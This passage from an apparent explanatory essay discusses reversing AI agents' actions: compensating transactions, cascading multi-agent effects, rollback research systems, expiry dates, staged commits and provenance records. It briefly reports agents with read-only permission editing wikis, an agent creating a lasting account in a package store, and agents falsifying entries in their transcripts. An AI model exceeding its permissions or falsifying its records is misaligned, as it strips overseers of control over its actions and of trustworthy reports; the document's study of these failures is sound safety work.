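| 1. Purchase | The shop reserves the machine | Release the reservation | Other customers may have seen "sold out" |
| 2. Payment | The shop charges $200 | Refund $200 | Two entries on the statement, perhaps a card fee |
| 3. Shipment | The shop sends the parcel | Recall the parcel | Postage both ways and several lost days |

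The shop recalls the parcel before it refunds the money. If it refunded the money first and the recall then failed, it would have neither the machine nor the $200. Later steps generally depend on earlier ones, so it is safer to reverse the later steps first.

Sagas deal with jobs that fail partway through. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) also covers transactions that complete correctly but later turn out to have been mistakes. Many errors by AI agents are of this kind. For example, an agent may order the wrong machine even though the shop's software works perfectly.

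### When other agents have already responded

A saga's weakness is that others can see each step as soon as it takes effect. Suppose the coffee machine was the last one in stock. While the order stands, the shop's restocking agent sees an empty shelf and orders 50 more, and its pricing agent raises the price. Cancelling the purchase puts one machine back on the shelf, but the 50 are still on their way. The saga has no compensating action for them because the restocking order wasn't one of its steps.

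Responses to an agent's actions prompt further responses, so the number of actions to reverse can grow quickly. Suppose each action prompts three more (a reproduction number of 3) and 5 per cent of actions cannot be reversed.

| Rounds before someone stops the loop | Actions that depend on the first | Expected number that cannot be reversed | Chance that all can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.15 | 86% |
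| 2 | 12 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 3 | 39 | about 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 120 | 6 | 0.2% |

After four rounds there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 dependent actions, and on average six of them cannot be reversed. Stopping after two rounds leaves a better-than-even chance that every action can be reversed. The calculation assumes that each action is equally likely to be irreversible, independently of the others.

The position of the irreversible actions also matters. If one of the first three is irreversible, 39 later actions depend on it, and reversing those may be a mistake. For example, a shop that rented extra storage for the 50 coffee machines should keep the storage if the supplier will not take the machines back.

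### Software that reverses an agent's actions

Researchers have begun to build undo functions for language-model agents. GoEX, a 2024 design from the University of California, Berkeley, lets an agent act before a person checks the result if the software can undo the action or limit the damage. This can save time because people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed command.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the outside world, where software can reverse only some changes. Fetching a web page can change the outside world. Agents' searches created new pages on shopping sites, and agents that had permission only to read the web edited wikis. The paper is therefore too optimistic in treating a fetch as an action that changes nothing and so never needs undoing.

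An agent's context also has to match the state of its environment. When a sandbox at OpenAI crashed and went back to an earlier state, its agent forgot messages that were still on the board. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this mismatch by restoring an agent's context and environment together. It also keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent does not repeat the same mistake after returning to a checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint works only for environments the software controls, which excludes a customer's inbox or another company's server.

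For other changes, some systems use compensating actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM generates compensating actions while it sets up a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS makes changes in small batches with a checkpoint for each, and uses a severity measure to decide whether an undo agent should reverse a batch. *POLAR* argues that people can check such a rollback only after it has happened, and proposes working out the recovery path before the agent acts instead.

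*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that first retries an action if it failed because of a temporary fault. If that does not help, the software asks the language model for another way to do the job. If that also fails, it goes through its log of completed actions and compensates for them, starting with those that depend on others. It then gives the model a report of what it reversed so that the model can make a new plan.

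In the coffee machine example, a log of the buying agent's actions would not include the restocking agent's order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that when several agents act at once, reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. It proposes deciding in advance which actions software can reverse fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for any that it cannot reverse. The paper describes rollback as the part of its design that goes furthest beyond what current production systems can do.

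*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents with lasting memories, permissions or other stored state. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the life of that state and finds that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving state than on recovering from errors in it or giving it up. The survey covers a selection of published work, so it does not show how many agents in use can undo their actions.

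Ding and colleagues describe deleting a record from an agent's memory as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", meaning that the agent no longer finds the record but the information may survive elsewhere, for instance in a summary. They list rollback in memory shared by several agents as an open problem, and propose scoring agents on how well they recover from bad records as well as on their answers. For shared memory, such a test should let a second agent act on the bad record before the rollback begins. Otherwise it would measure only the easy case, in which no other agent has acted on the record.

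Returning to an earlier state can also bring back an old fault. While looking for the cause of the runaway orders, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders then triggered the old program on those servers as well. Restoring a 4 July backup of OpenAI's package store would have brought back a lasting account that an agent had created there.

### Expiry dates, staged commits and records of origin

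Reversal gets harder with every round, so it helps to prepare for it before agents act. One way is to give each trace an expiry date, so that it disappears without anyone having to find it. This can also slow a loop, because fewer agents read the trace.

But accurate notes expire along with false ones. Suppose a team's agents keep 1,000 notes that each expire after 30 days, and checking and renewing a note takes two minutes. Keeping them all would take about 400 hours a year. The team could let notes about stable facts last longer, but somebody would have to decide which facts are stable. Expiry also doesn't remove copies that other agents have already made.

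A staged commit keeps an action as a draft until it passes a check. If the order for the coffee machine had stayed in draft for an hour, the restocking agent would not have seen an empty shelf, and the customer could have cancelled within that hour with nothing to reverse. But correct orders have to wait too. If one order in 200 is wrong, 199 customers with correct orders wait for each mistake the check could catch. Two agents may also draft orders for the last machine because neither can see the other's draft.

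In a fast market, an hour's delay would make most orders useless. Staging makes more sense for actions that are hard to reverse and rarely urgent, such as publishing a software package or sending an email to thousands of people.

A record of origin lists the earlier traces an agent relied on. Someone cleaning up could use it to follow the links from the first mistaken action to the 120 that depended on it. Such records help the person cleaning up more than the agent reading a note, since labels of origin alone made no difference in Chen and colleagues' memory experiment.

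It is not obvious which documents an agent should list as sources for what it writes. If it lists all 50 that it read, one bad document casts doubt on everything it wrote. If it lists only those it thinks mattered, it may leave out the one that misled it. Software outside the agent's control should record at least what the agent opened, since some agents on OpenAI's board falsified entries in their transcripts.

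Records of origin can also conflict with deletion. If a note's record shows that it relied on a customer's medical file, that link still reveals something about the customer after the file is deleted. The records also help only where other systems keep them. An exchange can trace every trade to a buyer and a seller, but the owner of a public website usually cannot tell who copied a page or what they did with it.
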